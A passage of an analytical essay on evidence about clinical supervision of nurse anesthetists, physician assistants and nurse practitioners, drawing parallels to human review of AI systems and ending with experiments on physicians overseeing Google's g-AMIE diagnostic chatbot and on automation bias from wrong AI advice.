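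A company could easily misread a similar result for AI. If it stops requiring employees to sign off on an AI system's reports and the error rate stays the same, the reports may not need review, or the employees may have been signing them without reading them.

### The anesthesiologists' objections

The nurse anesthetists' association paid for Dulisse and Cromwell's study, though the two researchers state that they alone are responsible for the analysis and conclusions. In its *Summary of Research Studies Comparing Anesthesia Professionals* (2015), the American Society of Anesthesiologists criticizes this funding, the study's weak adjustment for how sick patients were, and the way it identified nurse anesthetists working alone.

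This last objection concerns the billing code QZ, which means that a nurse anesthetist worked without medical direction. An anesthesiologist may still have helped without doing everything that medical direction requires. If so, some patients in the "alone" group had an anesthesiologist, which would make the effect of working without one look smaller than it is. For example, if working without an anesthesiologist raised deaths by 10%, but 30% of the "alone" group had one, the measured increase would be only 7%.

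The society can point to a 2016 study that found many hospitals using only this code have affiliated anesthesiologists. AANA replies that the median such hospital had 0.5 anesthesiologists and 2.3 nurse anesthetists, so the nurse anesthetists probably did most of the work. That is a good reply for routine cases. But hospitals may call a part-time anesthesiologist mainly for patients in trouble, and an expert probably matters most for those patients.

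The society also argues that finding no difference between two groups is much easier than finding one. This is a fair criticism of a study with so few deaths, but it applies equally to the research on access that the society relies on.

A review for the Department of Veterans Affairs was more cautious than either profession. In *The Quality of Care Provided by Advanced Practice Nurses*, McCleery, Christensen and colleagues (2014) found no difference in patient deaths between nurse anesthetists and physicians, but rated the evidence as insufficient and at high risk of bias. They thought the department's own records of errors and performance might be more informative than the published studies.

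### State practice laws and complications

In 2016, Negrusa and colleagues addressed the problem of small numbers by studying 5.7 million private insurance claims from 2011 and 2012. They compared states with stricter and looser laws on nurse anesthetists, and also compared anesthesiologists working alone, nurse anesthetists working alone and several kinds of supervision. According to AANA, the odds of a complication from anesthesia did not differ significantly in either comparison.

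*Effect of practice restriction, physician supervision on anesthesia patient safety* (Mathias, 2016) reports that complications did vary with patients' characteristics, existing illnesses and procedures. The records were therefore good enough to detect some risks, and a large effect of supervision on complications would probably have shown up too.

A larger sample does not correct for differences in case mix, however. States with looser laws may have healthier patients or send more of the difficult cases elsewhere. Private insurance also mainly covers people younger than Medicare's patients, and younger people are less likely to need rescuing when something goes wrong.

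Complications may also be the wrong outcome to measure. If expert supervisors mainly help patients survive complications, as Silber concluded from the Pennsylvania data, we would expect Negrusa's result even if supervision saves lives. Dulisse and Cromwell counted death after a complication, but they combined it with six other problems into a single yes-or-no measure, so an increase in such deaths could be hard to see.

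### Malpractice payments against physician assistants

*Medical Malpractice Payment Reports of Physician Assistants/Associates Related to State Practice Laws* (2023), a study in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, compared states' laws on physician assistants with malpractice payments from 2010 to 2019. It took the payments from a national database to which insurers and others must report them, and checked whether each state's law had any of six restrictions in each year.

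The study used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than simple chance would produce. The model included each state's population, economic conditions and limits on malpractice lawsuits. States with at least four of the six restrictions absent had no more payments than stricter states. The results for the individual restrictions were more mixed:

| Restriction absent | Payments by physician assistants | Payments by physicians |
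|---|---|---|
| Assistant limited to the physician's own scope of practice | 58% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Physician must co-sign records | 16% more | No significant difference |
| Cap on assistants per physician | No significant difference | 15% fewer |
| Law defines the relationship as supervision | No significant difference | 25% fewer |
| Physician must be on site or nearby, or meet in person | No significant difference | No significant difference |
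| State, rather than the workplace, sets the assistant's scope | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The result for caps is the most relevant to supervision ratios and is mildly reassuring. States without a cap did not have significantly more payments by physician assistants. But few physicians may reach the cap in states that have one, so the study does not show what happens when a physician supervises twice as many assistants.

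Some of the other results are too large to be believable effects of the law. Letting assistants work outside their physician's field seems unlikely to cut payments by more than half, since family physicians recommend that the two work in compatible fields for safety. The physicians' results cover every physician in the state, including the many who don't work with physician assistants, so a cap on assistants is unlikely to affect 15% of all physicians' payments. Other changes in these states probably explain part of both results.

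The increase after states stopped requiring co-signatures is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 35%. The table contains twelve comparisons. If they were independent and none of these laws had any effect, there would still be an almost 50% chance that at least one comparison looked significant.

The study suggests that dropping co-signatures may change who gets the blame rather than how many patients come to harm. A patient's lawyer may find it easier to blame a physician who signed the record. Payments by physicians fell when the requirement was absent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. But physicians may also have caught some mistakes when they read the records. Payments for temporary injuries were about 27% higher in states that did not require a physician to be nearby or to meet the assistant. Requiring someone to read the work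 and requiring someone to be within reach are probably the two restrictions closest to real oversight, so these results deserve a better test.

The study had no outside funding. Its list of ideal laws was based partly on a policy of AAPA, the physician assistants' association, which favors letting each workplace decide how physicians and assistants collaborate. This explains why the study treats every restriction as a departure from the ideal, but it does not affect the counts of payments.

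### Why malpractice payments are a poor measure of harm

A malpractice payment is some evidence that a mistake occurred. *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2023) cites an audit of malpractice claims in which 73% of people injured by an error received money, compared with 28% of those whose injury did not involve one. But the audit included only people who made a claim. If a physician assistant misses an early cancer, the patient may never learn that anyone could have found it sooner, and so never make a claim.

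Payment records also omit some successful claims. If a patient agrees to drop the clinician from a lawsuit and settle with the hospital, the clinician need not appear in the database. The typical payment comes four years after the mistake, so a clinic that judged its oversight by payments would learn of problems late.

The number of payments also depends on how much work people do. The study of physician assistants measured payments relative to a state's population, so if a new law let assistants see twice as many patients, their payments might double even if each visit were as safe as before.

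The most serious problem is that supervision laws also affect who is legally responsible. A supervising physician can be liable for an assistant's mistake without meeting the patient. When a state ends supervision, malpractice payments by physicians may therefore fall even if just as many patients are harmed.

### Nurse practitioners and independent practice

Many states have ended physician oversight of nurse practitioners, which makes it possible to study the effects of dropping supervision. Markowitz and Smith studied 20 states that did so between 1998 and 2019, comparing the change in malpractice payments there with the change in states that kept oversight. For example, if payments fell from 100 to 72 where oversight ended and from 100 to 90 where it continued, they would estimate that ending oversight reduced payments by 20%, because 72 is 20% less than 90.

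Payments by nurse practitioners fell by 16% to 22%, but the drop was not statistically significant. These payments are so rare, at about three per state each year, that the study could easily miss a modest increase in harm. Markowitz and Smith also found no significant increase in disciplinary actions for unsafe practice. Payments by registered nurses, whom these laws do not affect, hardly changed, so it is less likely that some other reform in the same states distorted the results.

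Payments by physicians fell by 21% to 24%, probably in part because physicians were no longer liable for nurse practitioners' mistakes. But in one set of claims against internists that Markowitz and Smith cite, only 13.5% of payments were for failing to monitor subordinates, including ordinary nurses. Unless many similar cases were listed under other causes, the end of this liability can't explain the whole fall. Physicians may also have changed how they practiced or which patients they saw.

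Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, used a different design and reached a less favorable result for nurse practitioners. They studied 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which in December 2016 allowed nurse practitioners to work without physician supervision. The nurse practitioners saw younger and healthier patients than the physicians did, which can favor them in a simple comparison of outcomes. Their patients spent less time in the emergency department, and 0.8% of them later had a preventable hospital stay, compared with 1.4% of the physicians' patients.

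Chan and Chen dealt with this by using day-to-day changes in staffing, as the Stanford researchers did for anesthesiologist assistants. Departments generally set their schedules months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty should be unrelated to the health of the patients who arrive. By comparing patients who came to the same department at similar times, they could estimate the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner rather than a physician. Patients' health was about the same however many nurse practitioners were on duty, as the method requires.

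With this comparison, the result reversed. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer, their care cost 7% more, and they were 20% more likely to have a preventable hospital stay in the next 30 days, or about one extra stay for every 400 patients. The effect on deaths was unclear, with a range from 3.4 fewer to 1.1 more per 1,000 patients. The extra cost was greatest for the sickest patients, reaching 25% for those with the most dangerous diagnoses.

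A company could study oversight of AI in the same way if the number of reviewers on duty varied from day to day for reasons unrelated to the work. It could compare errors on well-staffed and thinly staffed days without having to choose which tasks get reviewed. It would have to check that the AI system received similar tasks on both kinds of day, and that nobody scheduled extra reviewers when they expected trouble.

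Chan and Chen estimate that having nurse practitioners treat a quarter of emergency patients would cost $129 million a year, after allowing for their lower pay. In 2019 they treated 11%. The American Medical Association, which campaigns against independent practice for nurse practitioners, has publicized the findings in an article, O'Reilly's *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, which wrongly states near the top that nurse practitioners increased the department's medical spending by $129 million.

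Both studies can be right. One extra preventable hospital stay per 400 patients would matter to a health system, but few of those patients would sue, so Markowitz and Smith would probably not detect it. Their study also measures what happens across a whole state when the law changes. Clinics can adapt by giving nurse practitioners the simpler cases, and those who already had little real supervision may carry on as before. Chan and Chen instead estimate what happens when the same kind of patient sees a nurse practitioner rather than a physician. Emergency patients also tend to be more complicated than those in primary care, where many nurse practitioners work.

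Neither study shows how much a supervisor would help. Chan and Chen compare unsupervised nurse practitioners with physicians who treat the patients themselves. A supervising physician might prevent most of the extra hospital stays or almost none. To find out, researchers would have to compare supervised and unsupervised nurse practitioners treating similar patients.

Chan and Chen also found much larger differences between individual clinicians than between the two professions. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. Within each profession, better clinicians were not noticeably better paid and did not get harder cases, which suggests that the departments had trouble identifying them. An organization that chooses AI overseers by job title could have the same trouble, and might do better to test candidates on cases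 with known answers.

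## Evidence reviews, staff surveys and inquests on physician assistants

Britain had over 3,500 physician assistants by 2025 and planned to have 10,000 by 2037. Many doctors objected that hospitals and family practices were using them to fill gaps in doctors' rotas. The dispute led to three reviews of the evidence between March and July 2025, which focused more on which patients the assistants see than on how many assistants a doctor supervises.

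### Patients with and without a diagnosis

*Impact of physician assistants on quality of care*, a rapid review in *The BMJ* in July 2025, covered 40 studies comparing physician assistants with doctors. According to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, the review found that assistants gave safe and effective care under direct supervision to patients who already had a diagnosis. It found too little evidence to support letting them assess undiagnosed ("undifferentiated") patients under indirect supervision, as when an assistant in a family practice sees someone with a new symptom.

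Only four of the 40 studies were British. Most were American and of weak quality. They relied on routine records and did not always adjust for differences between patients, so even the reassuring conclusion is uncertain. The two conclusions also involve different patients and different types of supervision, so it is hard to tell whether the patient or the supervision matters more.

There is good reason to think that who makes the diagnosis matters, and that it could matter more than the supervision ratio. Under indirect supervision, as under North Dakota's law, the assistant mostly decides when to call the doctor. Suppose an assistant sees 1,000 patients with new symptoms, 20 of whom have something dangerous. The assistant recognizes 14 of these and calls the supervisor, but sends the other 6 home. If the supervisor covered one assistant instead of four, the assistant would get faster answers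 about the 14 but would still send the 6 home without calling. A doctor who saw every patient, or who made the diagnosis before handing the patient over, might catch some of the 6.

British physician assistants usually take a two-year postgraduate course, while doctors take a medical degree of about five years and then two years of foundation training. *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) reports that newly qualified assistants performed about as well as new doctors in several areas but significantly worse in diagnosis. The General Medical Council, which regulates both professions, also compared what each should know at graduation. One of the biggest differences was in the ability to recognize complexity and uncertainty, which indirect supervision depends on.

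A diagnosis narrows what the physician assistant has to look for, but it does not rule out new problems, since a patient recovering from pneumonia can still have a heart attack.

### Why a lack of reported incidents is not reassuring

Greenhalgh and McKee (2025) reviewed only British research in *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK*. They found 52 papers from 2015 onward, of which 29 met their minimum standard. None examined safety incidents, and a doctor assessed assistants' clinical competence by watching them work in only one study, which covered four assistants. Greenhalgh and McKee therefore warn against treating the absence of reported incidents as evidence that assistants are safe.

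The studies were also too small to detect rare mistakes. One of the larger ones in family practice included 932 consultations with physician assistants. If assistants missed a dangerous illness once in every 2,000 consultations, a study of that size would have a 63% chance of including no such mistake. At that rate, an assistant who sees 20 patients a day would make about two such mistakes a year. The study checked whether patients came back within 14 days, so it would have missed a cancer that took six months to cause more symptoms. Leng notes that another study, in emergency departments, was only large enough to detect a 50% change in how many patients returned within a week.

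The way researchers judge a consultation may also affect the result. In one British study, reviewers read the written records and rated physician assistants' consultations as appropriate more often than family doctors'. In another, family doctors watched videos of 21 consultations by assistants and 41 by doctors, without being told which were which. They rated the assistants' consultations lower, even though the assistants had simpler cases. The studies differed in other ways, but a written record leaves out whatever the clinician didn't think to ask or examine. Someone who oversees an AI agent by reading its own summary may miss errors for the same reason.

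Greenhalgh and McKee found some support for physician assistants who worked on hospital wards or with low-risk emergency patients under suitable supervision. Assistants seemed to struggle in family practice, where they had more autonomy, more varied patients and less support. These findings fit the *BMJ* rapid review's conclusions, though Greenhalgh and McKee call the favorable hospital findings preliminary.

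### What the Leng review could count

Leng's team tried to fill the gap with other kinds of evidence. It assessed 608 research papers, audits and other records, kept 24 as core evidence, visited hospitals and family practices, and spoke with more than 1,000 people. It also asked official bodies to search their records for cases of harm.

One source was coroners' reports on preventing future deaths. Bindmans' *Relevant Aspects of Coronial Law* (2025) explains that coroners must write one when an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths and they believe somebody should act. A search of reports from 2013 to 2025 found four that mentioned physician assistants in hospitals and one that mentioned them in primary care. Given the number of assistants employed, this was more than expected in hospitals and fewer than expected in primary care.

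Five reports are too few to support either conclusion, and Leng's team did not test them statistically. The comparison with doctors was also uneven. The search probably missed some reports about doctors in training because its terms did not include "junior doctor", their usual name until 2024. On the other hand, analysts removed irrelevant results from the assistants' total but not from the doctors'. Coroners may also be more likely to mention an unfamiliar job title.

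The team also asked hospitals about "never events", serious incidents that should always be preventable, such as operating on the wrong side of the body. Across 40 hospital organizations that employed both groups, physician assistants and doctors in training had similar rates of these events. This is only slightly reassuring, because missed diagnoses, the main worry about assistants, do not count as never events.

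Leng recommends that safety systems routinely record which staff group was involved in an incident. Without this, nobody can tell whether one group has more incidents than another relative to the work it does. Similarly, a clinic that uses several AI models would need to record which model and version produced each output.

### What supervisors reported

The review's survey was open on a government website for about three weeks in March 2025 and received 8,558 responses. Of these, 6,864 were about physician assistants and the rest were about anesthesia associates, a similar role in operating rooms. Assistants and doctors gave very different answers:

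| Opinion | Physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely confident in assistants' supervision | 90% | 33% of consultants, 32% of family doctors, 7% of doctors in training |
| Diagnosing illness is appropriate for assistants in primary care | 98% | 29% |
| Diagnosing illness is appropriate for assistants in hospitals | 94% | 14% |
| The assistant's role is clearly defined in primary care | 84% | 5% of doctors in training |

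These percentages are a poor guide to what all doctors think, because anyone could fill in the survey and people with strong views were probably more likely to do so. Doctors in training were competing for scarce training posts and felt that assistants were taking some of their opportunities to learn, while assistants had their jobs to defend. Even a representative survey would measure opinions about safety rather than how many patients came to harm.

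The survey is better evidence that roles were unclear. If an assistant thinks the job includes diagnosis and the doctor who checks the work disagrees, the disagreement is a problem whichever of them is right. Doctors in training told the review that they were sometimes unsure who was supposed to check an assistant's work, and ended up doing it informally themselves.

Some of the doctors also had to sign prescriptions, because physician assistants in Britain cannot prescribe. They found this difficult when they had not assessed the patient. A doctor in this position can refuse to sign, but needs to examine the patient to make an informed decision, which takes much of the time that the assistant was supposed to save.

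Supervisors also often lacked time and training. Many doctors were concerned about how long supervision took, and Leng found that hospitals did not appear to have changed doctors' jobs to allow time for it. Doctors consistently said they did not feel competent to supervise other professions. Only 45% of those supervising physician assistants felt very or extremely confident in the arrangements, compared with 62% of those supervising anesthesia associates. The difference may be partly due to the setting, since one consultant usually covers two anesthesia associates in an operating area with established rules.

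In a study of six English hospitals, senior doctors were less likely to review a physician assistant's treatment plan than that of a doctor in the second year after medical school, even though physician assistants had less training.

Doctors also told the review that they regularly caught assistants' mistakes before patients came to harm. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, submitted nearly 600 comments describing about 100 incidents the writers said they had seen, mostly misdiagnoses followed by the wrong treatment plan. Leng's team read all the comments but could not verify them, so it left them out of the core evidence.

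If these accounts are accurate, assistants made serious mistakes and supervision prevented some of the harm. But the accounts don't show how often either happened. Supervisors can report only the errors they noticed, so 100 reported incidents could be most of the errors that assistants made or a tiny fraction. To estimate how often assistants are wrong and what share of their errors supervisors catch, a hospital could have a second doctor examine a random sample of assistants' patients, including those whose care the supervisor had already approved.

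### A missed hernia at an English hospital

One death that coroners investigated shows how supervision can fail even when the supervisor is an expert. Pamela Marking, 77, went to the emergency department of East Surrey Hospital on February 16, 2024. She had vomited blood-stained fluid, and her abdomen was tender on the right side and low down. She could not fully describe her symptoms because of memory loss.

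*Pamela Marking* (Henderson, 2025), the coroner's report on Marking's death, found that a physician assistant diagnosed a nosebleed and sent her home the same afternoon. The assistant did not understand the significance of vomiting combined with abdominal pain and did not feel Marking's groins. A complete examination would probably have revealed a hernia there. Two days later Marking returned with a blocked bowel, part of which was trapped in the hernia and losing its blood supply. She inhaled the contents of her stomach as the anesthetic for emergency surgery took effect, and she died on February 20.

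The assistant had discussed Marking with a supervising consultant, but no doctor saw her before she went home. The coroner's report does not record what the assistant told the consultant. An assistant who did not see the significance of the abdominal symptoms may have mentioned little besides the nosebleed. Henderson concluded that the assistant was "effectively acting independently" despite these discussions.

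The consultant had the authority to examine Marking or keep her in the hospital, and almost certainly knew how to check for a hernia. But the consultant relied on the account of the person who had made the mistake, so this expertise was of little use. An overseer's ability to catch errors depends on the information they have as well as their expertise.

It is unclear whether the ratio contributed. Neither the coroner nor the hospital said how many staff and patients the consultant was covering. A busy consultant is less likely to walk to the bedside, so a high ratio may have made the mistake harder to catch. But a consultant with only one assistant might also have stayed away after hearing about a nosebleed.

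The Royal College of Emergency Medicine already had a rule for patients like Marking. In its reply to the coroner, RCEM (2025) notes that in 2016 it published a list of patients whom staff should discuss with a senior doctor before discharge, including anyone aged 70 or over with abdominal pain. The rule is sensible because staff can follow it knowing only the patient's age and symptom, without recognizing that the patient is in danger. In Marking's case, however, a discussion took place and did not help.

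According to Surrey and Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust's *Regulation 28 Report* (2025), consultants at the hospital now choose which emergency patients are suitable for physician assistants, and a senior doctor must see each of these patients in person before they go home. The college is less strict and still lets the supervising doctor decide whether a discussion is enough. That saves time, but the doctor may have to decide from the same incomplete account.

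Marking's son could have provided another check by asking for a second opinion, but he had less reason to ask because he thought the assistant was a doctor. Relatives of other patients who died told Leng that they would have sought further help if they had known that no doctor was involved. Assistants at the hospital must now tell patients that they are not doctors.

A single death can reveal a weakness in how a hospital supervises its staff, and this one was serious enough to justify changing the rules. But it doesn't show how often the same thing happens, or whether a junior doctor would have found the hernia. Henderson also found that the way the anesthetic was started contributed to the death, and the hospital accepted that its staff should have pressed on Marking's throat to help keep fluid out of her lungs. Doctors were in charge of that part of her care, so the case can't be used to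 rank physician assistants against doctors.

### Leng's recommendations and what has happened since

Leng found no convincing reason to abolish the role but no case for leaving it unchanged. Three of her 18 recommendations deal most directly with oversight.

- Physician assistants should not see undiagnosed patients, except under national protocols for adults with minor ailments.
- Newly qualified assistants should work in hospitals for at least two years before moving to primary care or mental health services.
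- Each assistant should have a named doctor as line manager, who is accountable for the assistant's training and performance.

The restriction on undiagnosed patients has the best support, because the safety concerns raised with the review were almost always about diagnosis and first treatment. The exception for minor ailments could be a weak point, because somebody has to decide that an ailment is minor before an assistant sees the patient, and a nosebleed would probably qualify. A protocol would therefore need to exclude patients with warning signs, such as older people with abdominal pain.

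The two-year rule is plausible, since hospitals usually supervise new staff more closely and can notice problems sooner. But Leng cites no outcome evidence for choosing two years rather than one or three. A named line manager should reduce confusion about who is responsible, but that doctor may be off duty when the assistant sees a difficult patient. Marking already had a supervising consultant, so naming a doctor would not have helped by itself. Leng also recommends giving doctors training and extra time for supervision, which may matter more. None of the recommendations sets a supervision ratio for physician assistants.

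The government acted quickly to limit which patients assistants could see. Streeting (2025), then the health secretary, accepted all 18 recommendations on July 16, 2025. NHS England (2025) told employers that assistants must not see undiagnosed patients or triage patients (sort them by urgency). It also applied the two-year requirement to assistants newly entering primary care.

Changes that needed new institutions or laws have taken longer. According to the doctors' magazine Pulse, the government left professional standards and a system for certifying extra skills until later, and was consulting on a law to change the official title from "associate" to "assistant". In June 2026, the work was still in progress, according to a health minister's answer to a question in Parliament (Smyth, 2026, *Physician and Anaesthesia Associate Professions Independent Review*). The legal title was still "physician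 associate".

The sudden restriction could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare late diagnoses before and after July 2025 in family practices that employed physician assistants and in similar practices that did not. They would need to check that practices followed the new rule and that patients did not wait longer to see a doctor.

### How many assistants emergency physicians think they can supervise

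*Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* (Schreyer, Kuhn and Norton, 2025) reports American emergency physicians' estimates of a safe ratio, from a survey that 196 members of a professional academy answered in late 2023. The survey defined direct supervision as seeing every patient, and indirect supervision as discussing every patient, with or without seeing them. By that definition, Marking's care was supervised indirectly.

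Respondents most often said that one physician could safely supervise one physician assistant or nurse practitioner directly, compared with two or three physicians in training. Schreyer and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect the trainees' longer formal education. For indirect supervision of assistants and nurse practitioners, 60 of the 196 respondents said that no ratio was safe.

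Physicians were also more likely to call their workplace's supervision safe where physicians saw more of the patients. The odds were about five times as high where physicians saw all of the patients as where they saw none, but the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 26. Of the physicians working for staffing companies in community hospitals, 63% considered their workplace's supervision safe, compared with 84% of all respondents.

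The survey is weak evidence of what is safe. Fewer than 5% of the academy's members replied, and members worried about supervision may have been more likely to reply. Physicians also have a professional interest in limiting how much work others can do without them, and they may judge their own practice generously. Most called their current supervision safe, even though on average about 40% of visits at their workplaces were not directly supervised.

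Still, their low ratios seem reasonable for direct supervision. Suppose each assistant sees two patients an hour, and the physician needs eight minutes with each patient. One assistant then takes up 16 minutes of the physician's hour. Three take up 48, leaving 12 for the physician's own patients, and four would need 64.

In 2021, Florida raised the number of physician assistants one physician may supervise from four to ten. At the same pace, ten assistants would need 160 minutes of the physician's time every hour. The physician would have to leave most of the assistants' patients unseen and rely on the assistants to say which ones needed a doctor.

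## Experiments that test the overseers of AI

Hospital records show how patients fared under a supervisor, but rarely what the supervisor changed. Researchers can find this out in an experiment by saving a copy of the work before the supervisor sees it. Google did this in 2025 with an AI system that interviews patients, and for comparison gave nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians the same job as the AI.

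### Physicians supervising an AI interviewer

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms but leaves the final diagnosis to a physician. The arrangement resembles indirect supervision of a physician assistant. The experiment had three steps:

1. **Interview.** Patient actors played 60 scripted cases in text chats. They played each case three times: for g-AMIE, for one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and for one of 20 primary care physicians early in their careers. The interviewers could not give individual medical advice, such as a likely diagnosis or a recommended test. Afterwards they wrote up their findings, diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.
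2. **Review.** A more experienced physician read the transcript, the notes and the message without knowing who had done the interview. The 20 physicians in this role had a median of 12 years in practice, and all had supervised clinical staff. They could edit anything except the transcript, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.
3. **Rating.** Another 19 physicians, who knew the right answers, rated the notes as they stood before and after the edits.

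To keep g-AMIE within the limits, a second AI agent screened each of its messages and rewrote any that contained advice.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First diagnosis listed was correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
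| Overall quality rated favorably after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Another AI model scored the diagnoses against the scripts. g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists, while the two groups of clinicians each asked about 52% at most.

### What the overseers corrected and what they made worse

The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They improved the diagnoses of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10 cases and those of the early-career physicians in 12. Overall, the edits to the clinicians' work tended to help. The overseers did not know whose work they were editing, so the difference probably comes from the work itself. The break-even formula predicts this pattern when a worker is usually right.

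Chance may explain part of it, as Vedadi and colleagues themselves note. If a diagnosis already has a high rating, a second rating is more likely to be lower than higher, even if the edit changed nothing important.

The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or left out. Such errors were about as common in its notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The overseers also improved g-AMIE's follow-up plans but made its choice of tests worse.

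The overseers thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed a clinically important change. But the raters found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits, and in 43% of g-AMIE's cases they thought the overseer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. Overseers' own reports are therefore weak evidence of how much they contribute, and this is also a reason for caution about the British and American surveys of supervising doctors.

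Reviewing a case from g-AMIE took slightly longer than reviewing one from a clinician, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Reviewing a g-AMIE case still took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study, so a physician could review about five cases in the time three consultations take. If g-AMIE's interviews last about as long as a physician's, one physician could review the work of fewer than two copies of it running nonstop. In anesthesia, Medicare allows one physician to oversee up to four cases at once, but the physician attends only parts of each case.

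### How far Google's results apply

The comparison with g-AMIE is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. Physicians usually work out a diagnosis as they ask questions and then tell the patient. In this study, they had to type their questions and withhold their conclusions, with no training in either. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how well any of these professions do their normal jobs. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants also had more years of experience than the early-career physicians, so their better scores don't show that shorter training is just as good.

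The comparison of g-AMIE's notes before and after editing avoids most of these problems, but the overseers were also new to their task. They could not question the patient before deciding, and some said in interviews that they wanted more ways to do so. Nobody tested how well they would have diagnosed the cases themselves, so the gap in skill between them and g-AMIE is unknown. The early-career physicians' score of 53% suggests that g-AMIE may have diagnosed the cases better than the overseers would have.

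Scripted actors are also easier to interview than real patients, who may forget symptoms or have several illnesses at once. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and nearly all its authors work for Google. Google has an interest in showing that its system does well and perhaps that it needs little correction. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a newer model would probably make even fewer errors for overseers to find.

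### Wrong advice and the overseer's experience

The overseers in Google's study were all fairly senior, so the study can't show whether less experienced ones would have done worse. Other experiments have tested this on people with different levels of training by giving them advice that the researchers knew was wrong.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

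Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiologists in training. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The trainees read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and decided what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. Some estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

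A 2025 trial in Pakistan looked at a different kind of expertise, knowledge of AI. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wanted. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

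| Who judged the advice | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram readers, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammogram readers, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammogram readers, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Trainees, years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Trainees, years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Physicians with AI training | 84.9% | 73.3% (advice wrong in half the cases) |

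In both breast imaging experiments, wrong advice affected experienced people less, but the size of the difference varied widely. It lowered the accuracy of inexperienced mammogram readers by 60 percentage points and that of very experienced ones by 37, a drop only about two fifths smaller. Among the trainees in the other experiment, the drop was almost entirely limited to the newer ones. The effect on them was especially serious in cancer cases, where they chose the right next step 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one.

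Trainees resisted wrong advice better than very experienced radiologists did, probably because the trainees had an easier check to make. They read a written description of the scan, and if it describes a lump with jagged edges, an AI estimate of low risk is plainly suspicious. The radiologists had to find the lump in the image themselves, and they had just seen the system give ten correct answers in a row. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Expertise probably protects overseers best when they have clear evidence to check the advice against. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because each group had only ten trainees.

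The course in Pakistan did not prevent automation bias. After statistical adjustment, the physicians who received flawed advice scored 14 points lower on average across all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, they scored about 28 points lower on average in those cases. The course may still have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

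All three experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with having no AI, so they show how far people follow an AI system but not whether people would be better off without it.

### The public, medical students and physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate people were without AI. They showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked whether each one showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI system also provided a classification of each photograph, which was right for 10 of the 12.

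People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. Accepting every suggestion would have made them right 83.3% of the time. Among those who also saw a written explanation from a language model, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong ones lowered it by 21.1. Among those who saw only the AI's prediction, the effects were 8.6 and 14.6 points. Written explanations therefore made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

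In a harder test, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong suggestions hardly affected their accuracy, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a "firewall." This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. Even with an AI that was right about 79% of the time, their first choice was correct in only about a third of cases, so they may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to accept any advice.

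Xu and colleagues also gave the test to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. This is a better reason to believe that expertise helped. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* similarly found that medical students diagnosing ear infections were the most likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, and that the least experienced physicians were the next most likely.

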